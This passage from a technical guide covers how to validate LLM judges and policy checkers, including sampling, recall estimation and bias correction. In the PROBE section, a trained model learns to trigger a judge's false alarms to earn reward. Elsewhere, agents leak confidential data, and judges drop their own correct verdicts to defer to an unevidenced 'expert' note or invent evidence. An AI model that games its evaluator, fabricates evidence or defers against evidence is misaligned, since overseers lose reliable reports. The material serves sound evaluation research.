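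In other cases, the recipient has left the company, or a summary combines a document meant for partners with a confidential one the agent read earlier. Wu and Gong built a benchmark, PhantomPolicy, with 60 tasks that invite such violations and 60 similar tasks that are safe. Five models each carried out all 120 tasks as agents, and people reviewed the 600 transcripts. The reviewers changed 32 of the labels implied by the tasks' design, because the agents had not always acted as expected. The final count was 304 transcripts with violations and 296 without.

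A rule-based checker that checked only visible content, such as sums of money or the word "salary", caught 122 of the 304 violations, a recall of 40%. It raised only five false alarms, so its precision was 96%. Reviewing its flags alone would not have revealed the 182 violations it missed.

A second checker, Sentinel, had access to company records showing each recipient's status and who was allowed to see each document. It also tracked what the agent had read. Before an action went ahead, Sentinel applied it to a copy of the records and tested whether the result broke any of seven rules. It caught 267 of the violations (88%), also with five false alarms.

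Adding the policy text to the prompt does not supply the missing facts. When Wu and Gong gave the agents the company's general rules but not the status of particular files and people, violations on the risky tasks fell from 286 of 300 to 122. This large drop may come from greater caution as much as from correctly applying the rules. A judge that receives the policy and the transcript lacks the same facts as the agents did.

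Sentinel depends on complete records. In a separate test that started with full recall, Wu and Gong removed records at random. When they had removed half, average recall fell to 52%, but there were still no false alarms. An operator would only have seen fewer flags and could easily have mistaken that for better compliance.

The same two Atlassian researchers built both the Sentinel checker and the benchmark, and Sentinel's rules match the benchmark's eight kinds of violation. Its recall therefore indicates what is possible with good records and well-matched rules, and a company with incomplete records should expect lower recall.

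### Exceptions within exceptions

Many rules have an exception, and the exception may have limits of its own. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested whether language models can apply such rules. One of their tests uses an invented law on spacecraft crews:

- A pilot needs at least 500 flight hours and a licence.
- Pilots aged 60 or over are exempt from this requirement.
- The age exemption does not apply to orbital missions.
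- Pilots with at least 1,000 flight hours are always exempt.

A pilot therefore passes this part of the law by meeting the basic requirement, by being at least 60 and not flying an orbital mission, or by having 1,000 hours. A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence passes because of the hours, but Claude Opus 4.6 rejected this pilot in all three runs.

In March 2026 the model was right on 61 of 68 cases under this law, and all seven errors were rejections of people who qualified. The researchers ran each of the seven cases ten times, and all 70 answers were wrong. A prompt that told the model to consider each exemption separately reduced the wrongful rejections from seven to four but introduced 20 wrongful approvals, so accuracy fell from 90% to 65%.

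A policy checker raises a false alarm when it overlooks an exception and misses a failure when it overlooks a limit on an exception. Both errors occurred in the study. In a harder set of 20 insurance cases, three of the four model configurations approved a claim that the policy excluded.

These error rates had changed by April 2026. With the same prompt and model name, Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 67 of the 68 spacecraft cases. Claude Opus 4.7 was right on all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 62 correct to 60, a change small enough to be noise. Language models can therefore get better at handling nested exceptions, but a team that measured its checker in March would have had the wrong error rate a month later.

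All three authors work for Aethis, which develops the rule engine the paper proposes as an alternative. This gives them an interest in finding that language models fail at the task, though they have published the test cases and results for others to check.

### A judge that flags too much

Unlike most of the judges above, which missed violations, the judge in *PROBE* flagged too many. It flagged 77% of the policy instances, while people found violations in only 20%.

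The judge assessed four clauses of a flight-booking policy, and its precision differed greatly between them.

| Clause | Precision |
|---|---|
| Mention premium options when they are available | 65% |
| Do not reveal internal pricing | 18% |
| Suggest a round trip where appropriate | 12% |
| Get explicit confirmation before changing a booking | 0% |

The two annotators agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.985), but both helped write the paper, so they may share an understanding of the clauses that outsiders lack.

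The false alarms also distorted training. The project trained language models to play customers who get a booking agent to break its policy, and rewarded them partly for the judge's flags. With one training algorithm, flags for missing confirmation rose from 133 to 302, but a program that checked the same clause confirmed none of them. The model had learned to trigger the judge's errors, which looked like progress because the violation count rose.

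### Rule-based checks

*PROBE* therefore replaced the judge with programs on all four clauses, as programs already checked the other 16 clauses of the policy. With the new checks, the best trained models had provoked violations of 11 clauses instead of 12, because the supposed violations of the confirmation clause disappeared. The ranking of the methods did not change.

A program applies its rule the same way every time, regardless of the language model or writing style. It works well for clauses about amounts, dates, permissions and the order of actions. According to the paper, the new programs may miss violations that depend on meaning. For example, a program can easily test whether a confirmation came before a booking, but customers can confirm in many ways, and someone has to decide which ones count.

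Some checks also go untested because the agent never attempts the action they cover. In one set of 50 test conversations, the booking agent made 461 searches but only three bookings. In one conversation, a simulated customer repeatedly asked to book for eight people, but the agent never tried, so the check on passenger limits had nothing to examine. A clean result on that clause is not evidence that the agent would respect the limit.

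Simpson and colleagues say their engine guarantees only that it will apply formal rules correctly. A person or program must first find the relevant legal text and translate it into those rules, and an error in the translation produces the same wrong verdict every time. The engine's perfect score on the paper's 225 main cases is no evidence that the translation is correct, because the rules it applied also served as the answer key.

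Its results on outside cases are more informative. A language model extracted the facts from 949 cases in LegalBench, a public benchmark of legal reasoning, and the engine then applied the rules. This combination was right on 94.8% of cases, compared with 91.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 92.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. Much of the advantage came from three tasks that the researchers chose because their rules have several parts. On six tasks chosen at random, the combination's accuracy was not statistically significantly different from that of either Claude model. Most of the combination's 49 errors came from tasks with only one clause, where the verdict depends almost entirely on the language model's reading of the text.

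Rules can also fail on cases their designers did not foresee. Of the 37 violations that Sentinel missed, 13 occurred in tasks that were meant to be safe, where the agent did something unexpected. In a simple pass-or-flag system, a clause that no rule covers never produces a flag, so the report looks the same as if the agent had complied. It is safer to have a separate verdict for cases the rules cannot settle, such as Sentinel's "clarify", which means that a person should decide. Wu and Gong counted "clarify" as a pass when they measured recall, and 10 of the 37 misses were cases that received this verdict. Holding those cases for review would have given a person the chance to catch the violations.

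## Why is reading through a judge's verdicts not enough?

Many teams accept a judge after someone opens a few dozen transcripts, reads the judge's verdicts and reasons, and finds them sensible. This informal review catches a judge that is plainly broken, but it is a poor way to find silent failures, partly because the reader sees few cases and partly because the judge's output influences which cases the reader opens and how they interpret them.

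### How many transcripts it takes to meet one miss

Suppose a judge wrongly passes a failure in 0.4% of all traffic, or 4 transcripts in every 1,000. The chance that 50 random transcripts contain no such miss is 0.996^50, or 82%. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one, the reader needs a sample of n transcripts, where

0.996^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.996 ≈ 748

Dividing 3 by the miss rate gives nearly the same answer (3 / 0.004 = 750) and works for any small rate.

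The figure of 750 transcripts is optimistic because it assumes that the reader recognises every miss. A reader who notices only half of them needs about 1,500. A single miss also looks like an ordinary mistake, so a reader might need to see three before suspecting a pattern. For the same 95% chance of seeing at least three, the reader needs nearly 1,600 transcripts, even if they recognise every miss.

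Finding no judge errors in 50 transcripts is weak evidence that the judge has no large faults. In the worked example with 1,000 transcripts, 10% contained a violation. A judge that missed half of those violations would wrongly pass 5% of all transcripts, yet a random sample of 50 would include none of these misses about 8% of the time.

### Reading only what the judge flagged

Reviewers often read the flagged cases instead of a random sample, because someone has to act on those cases anyway. In the worked example, a person who read all 106 flagged transcripts would learn that the judge's precision is 83% but would see none of the 12 violations it missed. A judge that raised 53 flags, 44 of them correct, would have the same precision and half the recall.

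To learn what a judge missed, someone has to read cases that it passed. If reviewers read only the cases it flagged and calculate recall from those, they will get 100%, whatever the judge's real recall is. Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. It occurs when doctors perform the definitive examination only on patients whose first test was positive, so they never discover the patients the first test missed.

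Even when reviewers can open any case, they may rely on the judge's scores to decide which ones to read. In *EVALET*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten practitioners to look for problems in a judge's evaluations of short horror stories and advertisements. Each person used two interfaces, with 100 outputs and 15 minutes for each. One interface showed a score and a written justification for every output. The other split each output into fragments and showed a label, a rating and a reason for each fragment.

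The practitioners found an average of 2.3 problems with the judge when they used the whole-output scores and 3.4 when they used the fragments. Seven of the ten said they used the scores to decide which outputs to open, often those with 0% or 100%. One moved on whenever a perfect score came with a summary that seemed to make sense. That kind of review would not catch a failure that the judge had missed if the justification was convincing.

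In Kim and colleagues' small study, the fragments helped people find more problems. But the study had no independent count of the judge's errors, so it could not show how many problems people missed with either interface.

### Seeing the verdict first

A reader who sees the verdict before forming an opinion is no longer an independent check. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), five annotators chose labels for a set of quotes. They all fully agreed 8% of the time without help, and 38% of the time when the interface had already highlighted GPT-4's labels. With the highlighting, the labels most of them chose also overlapped far more with GPT-4's. The task was subjective, so the assisted labels were not necessarily worse, but a team validating GPT-4 against them would have measured much higher agreement than against the unassisted labels.

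A model's reasons can also sway the people who read them. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. The ratings changed when people also read a model's argument for or against the answer, even though people need no expert help with common sense.

Seeing a model's answers does not always raise annotators' agreement with it by much. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators corrected a model's labels for the emotions in 40 short texts and agreed with the model 70% to 80% of the time. When they labelled without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer. The researchers went back to showing the labels for the next 160 texts. With only two annotators and so few texts, the comparison could not rule out a sizeable effect, but the extra time explains why teams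 are tempted to give up blind labelling.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how well people check a model that they know is usually right. They were concerned with automation bias and confirmation bias. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to contrary evidence. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour whatever supports an existing belief.

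In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, then questioned a GPT-3.5 model, then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on three of the four. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but copying the model's direct answers would have given them 75%.

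Participants showed some discernment. After the conversation, the odds they gave to the model's answer had typically risen about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. The half who had first read the model's arguments for both options were more accurate than the others on questions the model got wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

For the second study, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. Participants read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them. In both groups, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later wave,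 when participants received $15 for each correct answer.

Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the experiment did not isolate it, because no randomly assigned group did the research without first seeing GPT-4's answer. A separate group of ten people who worked without the answer reached 73%, about the same as the 106 main participants. Two of the ten did better than all the main participants, and two did worse than nearly all of them. The participants were checking answers in fields they did not know, so a reviewer who knows the company's policy well may be harder to mislead.

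*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) describes a "rubber-stamp effect" in which people who verify a model's labels gradually stop examining them and just agree. The paper bases this claim on earlier studies of conformity, trust and fatigue, and does not measure the effect. It does measure circularity, which arises when a system uses the same judge that later grades it.

In one study of 60 search systems from a public evaluation, an LLM judge and human assessors disagreed about which of two systems was better in 8% of pairs. The researchers then used the judge to reorder each system's search results and graded the systems again. The reordering improved the results by human standards too, but disagreement rose to 18% of pairs. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 with the judge, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels. This is strong evidence about systems that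 contain their own judge, but not about human reviewers. A similar circularity can arise in a review if the people who supply the reference labels have already read the judge's verdicts.

### Standards that change during the reading

A reader's idea of a good output changes with the outputs they see. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) named this criteria drift. As *RubricCraft* (2026) summarises the finding, people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading changes the criteria, and some criteria exist only in relation to the outputs people have seen.

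For example, a reviewer of customer-service transcripts may not think about identity checks until the tenth transcript, when an agent changes an account without one. The reviewer has then judged the first nine transcripts by a looser standard than the rest. Unless the reviewer rechecks those nine, the count of the judge's errors will reflect both the judge's mistakes and the change in the reviewer's standard.

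*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found similar behaviour in people who evaluated chatbot answers over several rounds. They became more familiar with the criteria, but not necessarily more accurate. They often confused separate criteria, and tended to judge credibility by the number of sources, whether or not the sources were authentic or relevant. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) takes criteria drift as the starting point for a scoring tool that helps users derive rules from examples instead of writing them all in advance. These studies support the idea that standards change, but they do not establish how many verdicts change as a result.

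Drift is a bigger problem when the reader also sees the judge's reasons. Someone who starts with a vague idea of what "helpful" means may adopt the judge's idea of it after reading thirty well-argued justifications. They would then disagree with the judge less often as the review went on, even though the judge had not improved.

### A second model as the reviewer

A second model can read far more transcripts than a person can, but the first verdict can influence it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agentic judges, which can run code, query databases and inspect files before deciding. The study used four judge models and five sets of tasks whose correct verdicts were known from separate automatic checks.

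Each judge first assessed an agent's work three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process with a note in the judge's prompt stating that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note contained no evidence, yet it overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. Even a hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10%.

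The judges often had the right evidence. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed all 200 were there but still failed the agent, writing, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." Brown and colleagues had three models, including one of the tested judges, Claude Opus 4.7, classify the overturned verdicts. In 67% and 75% of the two Claude judges' overturned verdicts, the judge had investigated properly and reached the right conclusion, then deferred. The two open-weight judges more often invented evidence or stopped investigating too soon.

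In another test, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the note influenced the judge most when it was attributed to a domain expert and least when it was attributed to an earlier LLM judge. Even in that last case the effect was substantial, which matters for any pipeline that passes one judge's verdict to the next.

A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews cut the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%. The note always contradicted the judge's original verdict, so it was right whenever the judge had been wrong, and the instruction also cut the share of those errors that it corrected from 30% to 12%. A team that wants an independent second opinion can avoid the problem by leaving the first verdict out of the prompt.

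Even when the verdict is left out, a reviewer can be influenced by the agent's own account of how carefully it checked its work. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, expected that such accounts might make a reviewing model gullible, but found the opposite. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks, giving 4,551 usable judgments. Each recommendation either met all of the customer's requirements or broke exactly one, and a customer review on screen always revealed the fault. The researchers varied only how the evidence was labelled and how much detail the agent's account contained. In the most elaborate version, the agent explicitly claimed to have verified the requirement that a faulty recommendation broke.

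The models rejected at least 99% of the faulty recommendations at every level of detail. But when the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, the models wrongly rejected 39% of sound recommendations with no account and 60% with the most elaborate one. For Qwen3-Next-80B, this rate rose from 58% to 96%, and the model's stated confidence was almost the same when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it correctly accepted one. The rates for the two Claude models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

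In about 60% of these false alarms, the model's stated reason was that it could not tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the restaurant's name to each review removed that complaint and cut Qwen's false-alarm rate with the most detailed account from 96% to 65%. With the names added, false alarms still rose with the amount of detail in the three models that were not from Anthropic. If half of 1,000 recommendations were faulty, a detailed account would prevent about 7 misses but add 105 false alarms compared with no account.

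This seems to conflict with *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, in which plausible explanations made 14 judges about 13 percentage points less likely to reject a wrong answer. With an explanation, judges accepted more than a third of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one. One likely difference is that the judge could check the claim more easily in the restaurant tasks, which showed the decisive fact on the screen in plain text. The prompt in those tasks also warned the model that the assistant was sometimes wrong. Chen and colleagues note that their result does not cover concealed errors, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to find. An agent's account of its own work can therefore make a second model either more likely or less likely to reject a wrong answer.

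### Errors that models share

Even a second model that sees neither the first verdict nor the agent's description of what it did may make the same mistakes as the first. In the worked example, the judge missed 12 violations, ten of them cases in which an agent changed an account without an identity check. If a second model also had 88% recall but made its errors independently, it would catch ten or eleven of the 12. If it also missed the violations involving identity checks, it would catch at most two. The two models would then agree on the other ten cases, which would seem to confirm that they contained no violations.

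Published measurements suggest that models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened more often when the models were individually accurate, and when they shared a developer or base architecture. A team that picks the two strongest models as judge and reviewer may therefore get less independence than it expects.

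*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) turns this overlap into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 2.18 votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the test set, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of the errors on those 51 items were wrong choices of the label "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5% of the test set.

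Using a different kind of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The LLM judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort. The paper lists shared training, overly literal reading, unwritten conventions in the rubric and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes, but its data cannot separate them. If the rubric or the reference labels are at fault, adding another model will not fix the problem.

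Judges on a panel can largely agree and still be wrong. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) examined panels of 5 to 17 judges on five benchmarks and found that the majority was wrong on 19% to 37% of items. Some of these errors were about which of two chatbot answers people prefer, a question on which people often disagree. The paper's risk score combines the judges' probabilities with, where the data were available, how much verdicts changed after small alterations such as swapping the order of the answers. The average error rate was 14.7% in the half of the items that this score rated least risky, compared with 17.4% in the half chosen by the best simpler measure. Such a score can help people decide which verdicts to read first, but many errors remain among those it rates as low-risk.

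A second model is most useful when it disagrees with the first, because each disagreement gives a person a specific case to check.

### What makes a review systematic

Informal reading can reveal kinds of failure that nobody has listed. People found faults in the food-ordering agent this way that didn't fit any category in the judge's rubric, so a test built from that rubric would have left them out.

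Active reading, such as questioning the model, also works better than checking whether an explanation sounds reasonable. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, participants reached the right answer in 72 conversations even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning.

It therefore makes sense to read freely first and measure afterwards. During the free reading, readers write down criteria, including rules for borderline cases. The measurement needs new transcripts, drawn at random from all traffic and not only from those the judge flagged. Readers apply the criteria and record their own verdicts before they see the judge's. If the criteria have to change during labeling, the readers relabel the earlier transcripts.

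A second person should label at least part of the sample independently, because careful readers also miss real defects, as both annotators of the food-ordering conversations did. If the two readers discuss a case before recording their labels, the second label is no longer an independent check.

Teams that find blind labelling too slow and let reviewers see the judge's verdicts can still test how closely the reviewers are reading. Dietz and colleagues propose inserting deliberately wrong labels among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers correct. If reviewers correct only 12 of 20 reversed verdicts, they are probably also missing a large share of the judge's real errors. That share may be higher than the 40% of reversed verdicts they missed, since a verdict reversed at random is often easier to spot than a mistake that comes with a persuasive reason.

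## How do human labels yield an error rate for the judge?

To estimate a judge's error rate, people label a random sample of transcripts, including some that the judge passed. If the evaluator knows each transcript's chance of being sampled, each labelled transcript represents a known number of unlabelled ones. The evaluator can then use a few hundred labels to estimate how many failures the judge missed among thousands of transcripts.

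### Drawing and weighting the sample

The evaluator first divides the transcripts into non-overlapping groups called strata. The judge's verdict is a natural way to divide them because flagged transcripts usually contain far more real violations than passed ones. The evaluator can subdivide these groups by any feature that software can detect, such as the language or whether the agent changed an account.

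A program then draws transcripts at random within each stratum. The sampling rate can differ between strata, as long as the evaluator records it and no stratum has a rate of zero. If the program draws one in 20 transcripts from a stratum, each sampled transcript counts as 20 in the estimate. A transcript that a reviewer picked because it looked interesting can't be weighted this way, because its chance of being picked is unknown.

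Labellers apply the written criteria without seeing the judge's verdicts. Shuffling flagged and passed transcripts together helps, because labellers who know that a batch contains only flagged transcripts will expect violations.

Suppose a judge reviews 10,000 transcripts and flags 400. People label all 400 flagged transcripts and a random 480 of the 9,600 that the judge passed.

| Stratum | Transcripts | Labelled | Violations found | Weight | Estimated violations |
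|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 400 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Passed | 9,600 | 480 | 6 | 20 | 120 |

The estimated recall is 300 / (300 + 120), or 71%. Without the weights it would be 300 / 306, or 98%. This overestimate is a milder form of the verification bias that arises when people read only flagged cases. Specificity is about 99%, since the judge passed an estimated 9,480 of 9,580 sound transcripts.

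The recall figure is uncertain because the estimate of 120 misses is based on six transcripts. The 95% confidence interval for 6 in 480 runs from 0.46% to 2.7%, or about 44 to 259 misses among the 9,600. Recall could therefore be from about 54% to 87%. Labelling four times as many passed transcripts would roughly halve the width of this interval.

Extra labels on flagged transcripts improve the recall estimate much less than extra labels on passed ones. If the team had divided the same 880 labels between 100 flagged and 780 passed transcripts, the standard error of recall would have fallen from about 8 percentage points to under 7.

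### Recall in each class

The same labels can expose a silent failure. Suppose four of the six missed violations involve a skipped identity check, but only 5 of the 300 caught violations do. The judge then misses an estimated 80 violations of this class and catches 5, for a recall of 6%, with an interval of about 2% to 19%. For all other violations, estimated recall is 295 / (295 + 40), or 88%.

Four misses were enough to show that the judge catches almost no violations of this class, but showing that a judge handles a class well takes more cases. If a random sample contains ten violations of one kind and the judge flags all ten, the lower bound of the 95% interval for recall is still only 69%. With 30 out of 30, it is 88%.

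A rare class may need its own stratum. If only 500 of the 10,000 transcripts involve an account change, people can label all 500, and each label has a weight of 1. When ordinary traffic contains too few violations of some kind, the evaluator can add cases constructed to have known labels.

### Mistakes and disagreements in the labels

The weights also multiply the labellers' mistakes. If the labellers overlooked three violations among the 480 passed transcripts, the correct estimate would be 180 misses and a recall of 63%. If they instead wrongly marked 1% of the sound transcripts as violations, that would add about five false misses to the six real ones and lower the estimated recall to 58%. A second person can, with little effort, recheck every violation found among the passed transcripts and a random sample of the rest.

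The Chrome for Developers guide *Build an expert judge* advises aiming for a kappa of at least 0.61 between experts. Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of exactly 0.61 between the two people who labelled 80 conversations with the food-ordering agent, with a 95% interval of 0.33 to 0.83. A small double-labelled sample can therefore meet the target by luck.

Most of the disagreements in that sample were oversights, which the labellers could settle by looking again. Others persist however carefully people read, because the criteria allow more than one reasonable answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when such cases still get a single label.

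Validations usually require each person to choose one answer per case, then combine the answers into one label, often by majority vote. A person who finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable has to pick one, and the record doesn't show that they would have accepted the other. People and judges may also choose differently when both answers seem reasonable.

This can lead a team to choose the wrong judge. Suppose 20 of 100 comments are borderline, and labellers who must pick one label call them "not toxic". Judge A also calls these 20 "not toxic" but gets 10 of the 80 clear comments wrong. Judge B calls the 20 "toxic" and gets all 80 clear comments right. Judge A agrees with the labels on 90% of comments and Judge B on 80%, so A appears better. But for a platform that removes anything a reasonable person could call toxic, B is right on all 100 comments and A on only 70.

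In one toxicity task, Guerdan and colleagues compared eight judges with people who could select every answer they considered reasonable. Mistral Small did best on this measure, but it ranked second worst when people had to choose one answer. Claude Sonnet 3.5, which ranked first under forced choice, was 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 tasks and nine models, and the largest shortfall it reports is 31%.

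Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal which answers people found reasonable only if labellers were told what to choose when several fit, so more labellers would not solve the problem. Labellers can instead mark every answer they find reasonable, or use a "maybe" option reserved for such cases. The judge's users can then decide whether to treat a borderline case as a violation.

### Correcting a reported violation rate

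Once a team knows a judge's recall and specificity, it can correct the violation rate that the judge reports on new transcripts. The labelled cases that supply the two figures are called a calibration set. The judge's flags consist of the violations it catches and the sound outputs it wrongly flags:

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Prevalence is the true share of transcripts with a violation. Grouping the terms that contain it gives:

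flag rate = prevalence × (recall + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge in the example flags 6% of the next month's transcripts. With a recall of 71.4% and a specificity of 98.96%, the corrected rate is 7.0%. The low and high ends of the recall interval give 9.4% and 5.8%, so imprecision in the calibration carries over to the corrected rate.

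*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to judges that mark answers correct or incorrect. It treats a correct answer as the positive, so its "sensitivity" is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and its "specificity" is the share of incorrect answers that the judge rejects. When a flag is the positive result, the first is specificity and the second is recall. The formula works under either convention, but anyone who copies the paper's figures into a flag-based calculation without swapping them will get the wrong result.

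In one example, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. A model that is right half the time would score 60%, and a model that is right 90% of the time would score 84%. The raw scores are too high for the weaker model and too low for the stronger one, so a 40-point difference shrinks to 24 points.

Lee and colleagues also show how to calculate a confidence interval for the corrected rate. Leaving out small-sample adjustments and writing their formula in terms of violations, the variance is approximately:

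[f(1 − f)/n + p² × r(1 − r)/v + (1 − p)² × s(1 − s)/u] / (r + s − 1)²

Here f is the flag rate on n new transcripts, p is the prevalence, r is recall and s is specificity. The calibration set contains v violations and u sound cases. Running the judge on more transcripts shrinks only the first term, so beyond some point only more human labels can narrow the interval. In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels, intervals of this kind contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at a few values of the true accuracy.

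The formula also shows which labels matter most. Suppose recall is 70%, specificity is 90%, and 10% of a very large set of transcripts contain violations. With 100 labelled violations and 100 labelled sound cases, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, nearly all of it from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. Lee and colleagues' proposed allocation rule would use about 50 violations and 150 sound cases, reducing the margin to about 7.5 points. This split improves the correction of the overall rate but makes silent failures harder to find, because it leaves fewer violations for estimating recall in each class.

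### When plain human labelling is better

A team could instead label a random sample of the new transcripts and use the share of violations without a judge. Lee and colleagues compared the two options for the same number of human labels, assuming the judge can grade unlimited transcripts.

This result is discouraging for rare failures. If recall and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the corrected judge to have the lower variance at even one prevalence. With both at 90%, it has the lower variance only when between 17% and 83% of transcripts contain a violation. With both at 98%, the lower end of that range is still about 2%.

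Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. None was accurate enough to give a more precise overall rate than human labelling. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. A judge can still be worth running when human labelling gives a more precise rate, because its flags identify individual transcripts that someone should review.

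### When the judge flags nothing

The Rogan–Gladen correction cannot recover failures from a judge that never raises a flag. With a flag rate of zero, the formula's numerator is specificity − 1, which is zero or negative. Zhang and colleagues point out that the correction therefore recovers no defects from the 100 food-ordering conversations in which the gate flagged nothing, even though people confirmed 23. If a judge cannot flag anything, its recall is 0 and its specificity is 1, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

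If labelled cases show that a judge has a recall of 70% and practically no false alarms, zero flags in 1,000 transcripts put the true rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. Without a measured recall, zero flags are compatible with any true rate.

Very low recall makes the corrected rate sensitive to small errors in recall and specificity, even when the judge flags some cases. For a 10% flag rate, Zhang and colleagues calculated corrected rates from 29% to 56% as they varied recall from 18% to 22% and specificity from 95% to 100%. They offer this range only as an illustration because they had not measured specificity, and their recall figures came from recurring fault patterns instead of individual conversations.

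### When the mix of violations changes

A single recall figure for all violations can mislead when the mix of violation classes changes. Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations in class A and 10% in class B, and never raises a false alarm. If 90% of the violations in the calibration set are in class A and the rest are in class B, overall recall is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

In the new traffic, 10% of transcripts contain a violation, and the violations are split evenly between the two classes. The judge has not changed, but it now catches 50% of violations and flags 5% of transcripts. Dividing 5% by the old recall of 82% gives a corrected rate of 6.1%, well below the true 10%. The error can't be detected from the flag rate alone.

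Lee and colleagues show in a simulation that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains unbiased when the calibration set and the tested answers differ in accuracy. They kept the accuracy of the tested answers at 50% and varied that of the calibration set from 25% to 75%. The alternatives they tested were biased under these conditions. This result assumes that the judge's chance of error depends only on whether an answer is correct. The correction therefore remains valid if the proportion of violations changes, but not if the violations become harder for the judge to classify.

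One remedy, which Lee and colleagues suggest for future work, is to calibrate and correct each group separately. In 10,000 new transcripts with 500 violations in each class, the judge would flag 450 from class A and 50 from class B. Dividing these counts by the judge's detection rates, 0.9 and 0.1, recovers 500 for both. This works only if software can sort all the transcripts into the two groups, for example by language. The estimate for class B is also imprecise, because a chance difference of ten flags changes it by 100 violations.

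### Sharing calibration between models

Teams often use one judge to compare several models and would like to reuse the same human labels for all of them. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a calibration method that models each judge's two error rates using only a few human-labelled datasets. With five datasets, the largest error fell to 1.2%, half that of the best ensemble of 14 models.

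Reusing labels from one model's outputs for another model is riskier, because the judge may find one model's mistakes easier to spot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures how well a judge spots mistakes using Youden's J (recall + specificity − 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J, so a small J magnifies any error in the calibration. For example, a J of 0.1 multiplies the error by ten.

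Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Scored against the known answers, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
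| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the raw error much worse and wrongly showed Qwen ahead with high confidence. Separate calibration removed the false confidence, but its interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, correctly showed Gemma ahead but overstated the lead.

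Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between models with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against sharing calibration, but sharing can still be unsafe when the interval includes zero. On the mathematics questions, the intervals included zero and the models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind, depending on the judge. The check also requires labels for each model, which offsets part of the saving from sharing.

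### Prediction-powered inference

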